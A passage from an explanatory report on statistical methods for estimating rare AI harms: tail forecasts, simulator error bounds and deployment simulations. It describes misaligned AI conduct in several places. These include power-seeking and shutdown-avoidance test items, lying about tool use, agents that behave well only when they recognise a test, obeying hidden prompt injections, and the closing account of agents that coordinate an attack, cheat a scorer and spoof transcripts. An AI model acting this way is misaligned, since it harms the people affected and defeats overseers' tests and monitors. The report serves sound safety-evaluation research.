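Like Uesato and colleagues, who varied the starting conditions, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, they varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models, taking the majority answer from several attempts at each question.

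The mistakes were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling, 82% of the mistakes by gpt-oss-20b came from questions with the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues exploited such patterns with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of questions, finds the names and numbers that appear most often in the mistakes, draws more questions with those features and repeats. They also drew 10% to 50% of the questions from the original distribution, so no weight could exceed 10.

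This method cut the number of questions needed for a given precision by a factor of 156 for one model on one problem. For every other combination of model and problem, the factor was at most about 17, and for some it was close to 1. The method works best when mistakes are rare and concentrated. But it learns only from mistakes already sampled, so if the early batches contain none, the proposal stays the same as ordinary sampling.

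Kim and colleagues mostly estimated failure rates between 0.01% and 3%, well above the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" in their title. They left out combinations with too few mistakes to estimate reliably. When a million questions produced no mistakes, they reported the ordinary binomial bound of 0.00053%, at 99% confidence. Their other intervals rely on a normal approximation. They compared these intervals with a near-exact answer and reported only settings where 98% to 100% of the intervals contained it. Someone testing a new model could not make that check. But because the weights have a known maximum, an evaluator could instead use a betting bound, which is guaranteed for any number of runs but gives a wider interval.

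| Study | What varied | Rarest probability with a reference value | Saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Response to a fixed prompt | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer responses |
| Yang and colleagues | Continuation of up to 50 tokens | About 10⁻⁹ | About 950 times less computing for single tokens, at most 35 for three |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a question | About 10⁻⁴ | Up to 156 times fewer questions, usually under 17 |

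### From single responses to agents

All of these language-model experiments involved single responses or single tokens. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which a simulated user replies to the model over several turns. The formula multiplies the weights across turns, but they leave testing it to future work. A coding agent that makes 200 tool calls of 100 tokens each produces 20,000 tokens, 400 times as many as the longest continuations that Yang and colleagues tested. Even if each token had a second moment of only 1.001, the second moment for the whole run would be about 480 million.

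One way to limit this growth is to alter the agent only at a few important steps. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. They suggest making a necessary part of the failure, the deletion command, more common without trying to represent the whole sequence. Some of the resulting runs will be harmless because the agent lacks permission, but these only waste computation. Leaving out some of the ways the failure can happen is much worse, because runs that fail in those ways may then have huge weights and never appear in the test.

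A developer with access to the model's probabilities could also borrow the method that Yang and colleagues used for their reference values. At each call, it could record the probability that the agent issues a particular destructive command, whether or not the agent does so. A run in which the agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of deleting the database but didn't would add 0.0001 to the estimate instead of zero. The method is practical only if the developer can list the dangerous commands, which is hard because a coding agent can delete the same file in many ways. It also can't reveal a danger that arises only in situations the ordinary runs never reach.

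## Extrapolating to harms not yet seen

Importance sampling and splitting require some idea of how the agent fails. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, requires only the largest values seen so far. It fits a curve to them and extends the curve beyond them. Hydrologists use it to plan for floods larger than any on record, and an evaluator could use it to estimate the clipping remainder.

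### The generalized Pareto tail

Choose a high threshold, u, and consider only the losses above it. In the 1970s, Guus Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands showed that for many distributions, the excess H − u approaches one family of distributions as u rises. This family is the generalized Pareto:

**P(H − u > y | H > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

The scale, σ, is in dollars and determines the typical size of an excess. The shape, ξ, determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index α = 1/ξ, so the earlier example with an α of 1.1 has a ξ of about 0.91.

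Adding up this probability over every dollar above u gives an average excess of σ/(1 − ξ), provided ξ is below 1. A loss exceeds u with probability P(H > u), so

**expected harm above u ≈ P(H > u) × σ/(1 − ξ)**

If u is the cap B, this is an estimate of the clipping remainder. The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. If σ is $50, the average excess is $100 when ξ is 0.5, $500 when ξ is 0.9 and infinite when ξ is 1.

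Losses above the cap are usually too rare to fit a curve to, so a company would fit the curve at a lower threshold and extend it. Suppose that an earlier version of the coding agent lost more than $10,000 in 30 of 3,000 runs, and that σ is $10,000. The table shows what different values of ξ imply for a cap of $1 million.

| ξ | Average excess over $10,000 | Expected harm above $1 million, per episode |
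|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | Practically 0 |
| 0.25 | $13,300 | Under 1 cent |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $4 |
| 0.75 | $40,000 | $95 |
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $606 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the average excess by five but the expected harm above the cap by about 150. The company can't estimate ξ precisely enough to choose between these rows. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the 30 losses give an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.04, which includes every value of ξ in the table.

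A lower threshold would supply more losses, but the generalized Pareto form is an approximation that gets worse as the threshold falls. One check is to plot the average excess against the threshold. If the form holds, the points lie close to a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). With 30 losses, each of the last few points depends on two or three losses, so the check is weak at the highest thresholds, where it matters most.

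The current version of the coding agent has caused no losses, so there is no loss data to fit. Extrapolating from runs without losses requires a quantity that varies among those runs.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows some unwanted behaviour. The aim is to measure this probability for a small set of evaluation queries and forecast how high it will go among the far more numerous queries in deployment. The method has five steps:

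1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 0.5 has a score of 0.37 and 0.9 has a score of 2.25.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The share of queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest is about i/m.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
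5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query. The exponent shrinks by a third each time the query becomes ten times rarer, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query, 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million. This forecast is possible even if none of the 1,000 evaluation queries produced the behaviour.

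A straight line here means that the scores have an exponential tail, so the method in effect fixes ξ at zero on the transformed scale. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, in which a model's error falls as a power of the compute used. They suggest that searching more queries for the riskiest one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is loose, so the case for using a straight line depends on how accurate its predictions are.

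### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The queries were meant to extract the answer, and the researchers measured how likely four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generation were to give it. In most experiments they used the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence containing the answer, or a key word in that sentence, because a single pass through the model gives this probability exactly. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

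A second group of experiments concerned misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

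The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the evaluation scores and estimated the extremes from it. The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. "Behaviour frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
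| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. For the highest misuse probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with evaluation sets of 100 queries to 1.3 with sets of 1,000. The errors for misaligned actions were small partly because those probabilities were much closer to 1 and had less room to vary.

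The direction of the errors matters for safety, and the line underestimated the highest misuse probability less often than the baseline did (34% of cases against 72%). Most of the baseline's disadvantage disappeared when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. On those measures, the baseline had a slightly smaller average error in the probability itself, but the line still had a smaller error in orders of magnitude.

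A model can reveal the same information in many wordings, so a fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would remain the highest. When the highest probability rose from below 0.5 in evaluation to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time.

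All the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model, but the experiments didn't test either. The forecasts also depend on only ten points and have no error bars, which Jones and colleagues list as something to add.

### Probability is not the size of harm

These forecasts estimate how likely the riskiest queries are to produce a behaviour, not how much damage that behaviour does. The method can therefore predict that a failure will appear in deployment, but the company would still need to fit a tail distribution to dollar losses to estimate the clipping remainder.

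Angell and colleagues show how much can be done without any fitted line. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of harm no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

**1 − F(τ)ⁿ**

They applied this to 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using 30% to forecast the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and because the split was random, rewordings of the same request would have fallen into both sets. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the evaluation data. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. A fitted line can still give a forecast there, but it requires an assumption about the tail.

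### Training a model to fail predictably

Whether the extrapolated line fits depends on the model as well as the forecasting method. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse why the forecasts go wrong and then train models in a way that makes the forecasts more accurate.

Part of the error comes from the fitting procedure. Even when the tail is perfectly exponential, a line through the ten highest scores tends to give forecasts that are too high. For a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation, the overestimate on average equals the effect of making the deployment another 4.6 times bigger. Overestimating is the safer error, and this bias would help explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

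The tail may also curve, in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on scores from a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, forecasting the maximum of 50,000 scores from samples of 5,000. On average, the method overestimated the highest toxicity and the longest reply, but underestimated a measure of how improbable the text was to a language model. They conclude that different scores need different corrections, and suggest that the economic cost of failures may have a heavier tail than any of the scores they examined.

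The most dangerous error arises when a distinct group of risky queries is missing from the evaluation but present in deployment. If a share ε of queries belongs to the group, the chance of this is about

**e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε))**

If a group of tasks makes up one in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that an evaluation of 3,000 tasks includes none of them while a deployment of a million includes some. The line is then fitted only to ordinary tasks, and the forecast can be far too low.

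Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast error. At each step, they randomly divide a pool of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the evaluation set to forecast the risk on the riskiest deployment tasks, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. Used alone, this adjustment often made models more predictable by making them riskier. In one illustration, the forecast chance of failure on the worst prompt was 35%, but the true chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. The full method therefore ignores any task on which the adjustment would increase the risk.

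They tested it in two settings:

- **A password game.** Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, received a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. The score came from the probability that the password would be the next word. About one prompt in 310 was an attack optimised against the model, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 contained about three.
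- **A grid of 64 squares.** A small neural network had ten moves to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. The score was the network's regret, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. Each evaluation set had 96 layouts and each deployment set had 1,920.

The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst case, on passwords and layouts outside the training data. "Safety training" means training the model directly to reduce risk. "Correction" means a linear adjustment of the forecast, learned from the training examples.

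| Approach | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | Under 20 | 6 |
| Safety training | Under 20 | 15 |
| Safety training and correction | Under 20 | 26 |
| Forecast training | About 60 | 14 |
| Forecast training and correction | About 75 | 52 |

Forecast training didn't sacrifice safety. In the password game, forecast training and safety training both cut the chance of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude, but forecast training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations far less. On the grid, forecast training cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for safety training.

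Forecast training helped much less with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where it reduced the squared error by a factor of about 1.4, or 1.65 with the correction. There were only three repetitions, and the uncertainty was large. The forecasts for the larger model were better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. These results aren't enough to say how the method would work on a leading commercial model.

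The training data also included the rare attacks, so the final test used new passwords but a kind of attack the model had already seen. The experiment therefore shows that developers can make a known type of rare failure less severe and easier to forecast, but not that training on known failures makes unknown ones predictable.

### How far this reaches for agents

Neither study tested anything close to a coding agent that makes 200 tool calls. Jones and colleagues tested single responses and multiple-choice answers, and the password game was about a single word. The grid involved several steps, but at most ten, and was simple enough to calculate the regret exactly. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that estimating the regret from sampled runs instead would be a substantial extension.

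For the coding agent, sampled runs are the only option. Each task, such as "move this service to the new database", would have its own elicitation probability, the chance that the agent does harm while carrying it out. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 100,000 episodes, and most tasks with a harm probability well below 1% would still show no harm. An estimate of zero has a score of minus infinity, so it can't go on the graph. Jones and colleagues had the same problem with single responses, and when fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour after 100 responses each, they increased the number of responses per query to 500. With 3,000 episodes in total, the company could run only 30 tasks 100 times each.

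The methods in the previous section for estimating one query's probability could reduce this cost, but they too are largely untested on long runs. The alternative is a risk score that varies across harmless runs, such as the value of the files the agent could have overwritten with its last command. The line can be fitted to any numerical score, but the company would then have to show that a high score leads to real harm in a predictable way.

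### Forecast or guarantee

A forecast from a fitted tail assumes that the model is right, and any confidence interval around it accounts only for chance variation in the data. The coding agent's sampling bound holds with 95% confidence for every distribution of harm below the cap, but a 95% interval for ξ loses that guarantee if the tail changes shape beyond the largest observed loss.

Critics can object that the most important failures are the least likely to follow the pattern of the others. Extrapolation works if the worst cases in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst cases in testing. There is no reason to expect the same curve to fit deliberate misbehaviour or a new kind of failure, such as an agent misusing a tool that none of the test tasks involved. Suppose the coding agent always deletes the database when it sees a particular phrase, which occurs in one task in 10,000,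 and otherwise behaves well. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the line in the invented example above would give a probability of about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 task, when the true figure is 100%. A more flexible curve doesn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto fit can correct for a tail heavier than exponential, but can't reveal a group of failures absent from the data.

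The reply is that other methods also rely on assumptions. No method can put a limit on unbounded harm from data alone, so any finite figure depends on a ceiling, a moment bound or some other assumption about the tail. The company can at least test a fitted tail by fitting the line to 1,000 tasks, forecasting the worst harm in another 9,000 and comparing the forecast with what happens.

This reply is right that assumptions are needed, but it overstates what the test can establish. Held-out data can check the curve only over the range they cover. Jones and colleagues note that their deployment sets were small enough to have served as evaluation sets, since generating millions or billions of queries for a check would cost too much. If a company checks its forecasts on 100,000 tasks and then relies on them for 100 million, a failure that affects one task in 10 million will probably never appear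 in the check, so it won't affect whether the forecast passes.

For a harder test, the company could remove every task involving one type of failure, such as leaked credentials, fit the line to the remaining tasks and check whether the forecast was high enough to cover the removed ones. Repeating this for each known type would give some idea of how often the next unknown type would exceed the forecast. But this still assumes that unknown failures depart from the pattern about as much as known ones do, which is doubtful for an agent that is trying to avoid detection.

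Forecasts can still help with decisions that don't require a guarantee. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should generate test queries, one that used little compute per query and could write many, or one that used more compute and wrote fewer but better queries. The forecasts picked the model that would find the riskier query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A wrong choice here wastes some compute, whereas a forecast that is too low before a release could leave the company responsible for a loss it had judged too unlikely to plan for.

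## From the simulator to the world

Forecasts from fitted tails, like all the earlier bounds, describe only the environment that produced the data. The coding agent's data come from a simulator, but its customers will run it on real repositories and servers. Applying the results to real use requires the third of the five terms in the opening section, the cap multiplied by the simulation gap. For the table there, we assumed a figure for how far whole trajectories differ between the simulator and reality, but the gap is easier to reason about one tool call at a time.

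### How small errors add up

Let γ be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's reply to a tool call and the real environment's reply, given the same history. Imagine the agent working on the same task in both environments, side by side. While the two histories are identical, the agent chooses its next command with the same probabilities in each. We can then pair the random draws so that both environments give the same reply with probability at least 1 − γ. The two runs stay identical for T calls with probability at least (1 − γ)^T, and identical runs do identical harm. Once they part, their clipped harms can differ by up to B. The difference in expected clipped harm is therefore at most

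**B × (1 − (1 − γ)^T) ≤ B × T × γ**

If γ is 0.00001, T is 200 and B is $1 million, this comes to $2,000 per episode. After 3,000 harmless runs, the company's limit would be $998 for sampling error plus $2,000 for the simulator. After 3 million harmless runs, it would be $1 plus $2,000.

The table uses the exact expression on the left, with the same cap.

| γ per call | Simulation term, 200 calls | Simulation term, 2,000 calls |
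|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | $20 | $200 |
| 0.000001 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 0.00001 | $2,000 | $19,800 |
| 0.0001 | $19,800 | $181,000 |
| 0.001 | $181,000 | $865,000 |

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose one real tool call in 100,000 returns a web page with a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent always obeys it and destroys a $1 million database. The simulator contains no such pages, so the agent is harmless in every simulated run, but its expected harm in deployment is $1,998 per episode.

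For most simulators, though, the limit is far too high, because using total variation means assuming that any difference could cause the maximum loss. A simulator that writes dates in the wrong format differs from the real environment on every call that returns a date. Its γ is 1 and the limit is the full $1 million, even if the agent ignores dates.

Two refinements can lower the $2,000 limit. If each call can do at most $5,000 of harm, a run that diverges from its twin at call 150 can differ from it only in the harm from the remaining calls. Adding up the possible differences gives a limit of about $1,000. The company can also exclude from T any calls that the simulator reproduces exactly. If a container runs most commands on a true copy of the repository, and only ten calls per episode need the simulator to invent replies from outside services, T is 10 and the limit is $100.

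The derivation assumes that both environments start with the same mix of tasks. If the mixes differ by γ₀ in total variation, the company has to add B × γ₀. A kind of task that makes up 1% of real use and never appears in testing would add $10,000 per episode.

### Why the cap is essential

If the agent in the malicious-page example destroyed $10 billion instead of $1 million, its expected harm would be about $20 million per episode, but γ would not change. The loss could be any size, so no γ above zero limits the difference in unclipped harm.

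A moment bound on the harm in deployment can again limit the expected harm above the cap. Real expected harm then exceeds expected clipped harm in the simulator by at most B × T × γ + M/B^ε. With the earlier values of M = 500,000 and ε = 0.5, this limit is $2,500 at a cap of $1 million and $1,500 at $250,000, the cap that minimizes it. Halving the $1,500 would require a simulator eight times as accurate. The moment bound has to hold for the real agent, and simulated losses aren't enough to establish it.

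### Can anyone measure γ?

The company can't estimate γ for text replies by comparing how often each reply appears in the real and simulated data. In 100,000 real replies and 100,000 simulated ones, nearly every reply would be unique, whether or not the two distributions matched.

A classifier can show that a simulator is inaccurate. If it is given one real run and one simulated run and identifies the real one with probability a, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and simulated runs is at least a − 1/2. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier, possibly the agent itself, might detect a difference that this one missed.

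The company could compare harm directly, without using γ, by running the agent in both environments on matched tasks. Zhao and colleagues point out that this measures the gap in harm but doesn't limit γ, because errors in different situations can cancel out. It also isn't much help when harm is rare. If 3,000 simulated runs and 3,000 real ones are all harmless, the measured gap is zero, but the real harm probability may still be as high as 0.1%. The real runs alone would have given that bound, and they would have exposed someone to the risk.

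A total variation distance of 0.00001 per call is an engineering judgment, but a developer can check how well its past simulations predicted what happened after release.

### OpenAI's forecasts against real use

The largest published check of this kind is OpenAI's deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing disallowed sexual content. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they then measured with the same grader.

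The study covered three releases, which gave 60 pairs of forecast and real rates. Their correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. When a real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts.

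The correlation is only weak evidence that the simulation's forecasts are accurate. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

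Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, but overall it did not (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but some of its errors were large. The no-change forecast is hard to beat when a new model behaves much like the old one. The simulation came closer on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

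The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation forecast | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

"Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. The real rate had tripled since the previous model, but the forecast was well below even the old rate. An error that large would raise the coding agent's upper bound from 0.1% to about 2%.

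Worryingly, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 also tended to be too low. Of the 20, 12 were too low and seven were too high. All five that missed by more than a factor of two were too low.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after GPT-5.4 was released but before they looked at its real rates. They later found a copying error in the no-change forecast for fabricated facts. Until they corrected it, the simulation appeared to have the better average score.

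### Where the forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated error caused by the simulated environment from error caused by the choice of conversations. To measure the first, they simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, where the tasks matched real use, so any remaining difference from real use came from the environment. To measure the second, they kept the environment the same and compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

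The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served real users, and they say they have since fixed it. If they are right about the cause, a few engineering faults caused larger errors than any shift in what users asked. Errors from the environment and from shifts in what users asked sometimes partly cancelled, so fixing one could make a particular forecast worse.

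Changes in use still matter. Within a single deployment, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between models, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. An outside auditor would have to use public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

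The method also has a lower limit on the rates it can detect. An audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after the model's release found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. Under these assumptions, the audit could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurred in about 0.003% of replies or more (one in 35,000).

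### Simulating an agent's tools

Most of this evidence comes from single chat replies, which require little simulation of the environment. Coding agents are harder to simulate because a tool's output depends on files, servers and earlier commands. OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools for its internal coding agents. It gave the model the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool calls and their outputs, and read-only access to network services.

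The realism test gave a classifier based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, and the classifier had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

By the rule above, the total variation distance is at least 0.38 for the first figure and at least 0.005 for the second, ignoring sampling error. Part of the difference between simulated and real runs may come from the agents, since GPT-5.5 produced the simulated runs and GPT-5.4 the real ones. But even a distance of 0.005 would make the coding agent's simulation term $5,000, and the true distance could be much larger. Near-perfect scores on such a test are therefore good evidence that a simulator is useful for measuring common misbehaviour, but they provide almost no evidence about failures that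 affect one run in 10,000.

A more direct check compared rates of misbehaviour in real and simulated sessions. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, the rates roughly matched, within the error bars. This is an easy case for the simulator, because the agent is likely to repeat many of its original commands and the simulator can copy the recorded replies. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, the simulator has to invent more replies when a new model takes a different path.

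### Using logs to simulate less

Simulation error matters less if fewer runs depend on the simulator. Zhao and colleagues study the case of an organisation that already runs an agent and wants to change one rule, such as which commands a safety check refuses. Their method, AGENT-RISK, replays each logged episode under the new rule. If the new rule would have made the same decision at every step, the logged outcome still applies. If the new rule would have ended the episode, the organisation uses its declared assumption about the aftermath, as with the safety gate described earlier. The organisation needs new runs only when the agent would have carried on differently, and those runs can start from a saved copy of the environment.

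If m is the share of episodes that need new runs, and each restored run is within γᵣ of the real continuation in total variation, the error in expected clipped harm is at most

**B × m × γᵣ**

Here γᵣ covers the whole continuation, not just one call. If the coding agent's company had to rerun 14% of its episodes and γᵣ was 0.002, the simulation term would be $280 instead of $2,000, assuming everything else about the agent and its users stayed the same.

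Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an agent that carried out tasks in a command-line sandbox, where harm meant breaking a declared policy. They considered two versions of a rule that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They wanted to approve a version only if its harm rate was at most 25% and its success rate at least 37%.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 7,200 logged episodes affected | 14% | 41% |
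| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, both methods | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because it contained no refusals and so no record of what the agent does after one. The reruns were enough to decide both, and they used 15% of the agent calls that the two full live tests used. This figure excludes the calls used to produce the original log, which the organisation would already have. The reruns used about half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

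The reruns underestimated live harm in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. That hardly matters when the limit is 25%, but if an agent had to keep harm below 0.1% of episodes, an error of 0.8 points would be eight times the limit.

### When reruns cannot settle the question

Zhao and colleagues prove that more runs are useless once simulation error reaches a certain level. Let ζ be the gap between the harm rate the organisation will accept and the agent's true rate. If m × γᵣ is at least ζ, a safe agent and an unsafe one can produce identical restored runs. No valid test can then approve the safe agent more often than it might approve an unsafe one.

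Below that level, simulation error makes the test longer. For Rule 2, the theory gives the following minimum average numbers of reruns for a 90% chance of approval and at most a 5% chance of approving a rule that is too harmful. Rule 2 affected 41% of the logged episodes, but whether harm occurred is already clear from the log in some of them, which leaves 35% unresolved. The calculation treats the log's figures as exact and assumes the same harm rate for all unresolved episodes.

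| Error in restored runs, γᵣ | Reruns needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 15 |
| 0.1 | About 36 |
| 0.2 | About 210 |
| 0.27 | No number is enough |

Rule 2 can tolerate a large error because its true harm rate is 9 percentage points below the limit. When the limit is 0.1%, even a perfectly safe agent is only 0.1 points below it, so a simulator can't be used to certify the agent unless its error is smaller than that. If every episode comes from the simulator, m is 1, and the distance between whole simulated and real runs has to be under 0.001. If that error is spread evenly over 200 calls, each call can contribute at most about 0.000005.

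Logs are also less useful when the change is a new model. In another test, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so all of them would have needed new runs from the first step. A developer releasing a new agent faces the same problem, and the full B × T × γ term applies.

### An agent that recognises the test

An agent that notices it is being tested could behave well in the simulator and badly elsewhere, which is a different problem from the accidental simulator errors discussed so far. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that bad behaviour in a test therefore shows that something is wrong, but good behaviour may only show that the agent knew it was being tested.

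An agent that recognises simulated runs weakens the bound much as a grader that misses harm does. If the agent recognises a share r of the runs and causes no harm in those, its harm rate in the test is (1 − r) times its real rate, so the company must divide its upper bound by 1 − r. If r is 90%, 3,000 harmless runs give an upper bound of 1% on the real harm probability instead of 0.1%. If r is 99%, the bound is 10%, and if the agent recognises every run, the test gives no bound.

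The B × T × γ bound still holds in this case, but it is useless. If a fake server name appears in every simulated run and in no real one, the total variation distance is 1, whether the agent ignores the name or acts on it.

Nobody can measure r directly, but there is some indirect evidence. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations, 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated deployment, so it could not tell the last two apart. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the traditional alignment tests.

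So starting from real conversations removes most of the obvious clues, at least in chat and for that model. A more capable model might notice subtler ones. Agents can also inspect more than chat models can, such as network addresses, file histories and the system clock. A monitor that searches an agent's written reasoning for suspicion will miss any that the agent doesn't write down.

Small cues can change behaviour even without deception. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with and without a notice in the prompt telling the agent about a safety check. With the notice, the share of episodes that ended early rose by 7 percentage points.

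### Agents that affect one another

The coding agent's simulated runs take place one at a time, each in its own sandbox. In deployment, thousands of copies may work at once, sharing repositories, credentials and message channels. If the company knows the average harm per episode under those conditions, it can still multiply that by the number of episodes to get the expected total, because expected harms add even when episodes are dependent. But isolated runs don't measure that average, because the agent in them can't interact with other copies.

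In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation, then worked together to get the scoring system to accept it.

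The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's figures that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack. Also, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any test that measures harm by reading transcripts. These agents were being tested rather than used by customers, but deployed agents with a shared channel could spread a discovery in the same way.

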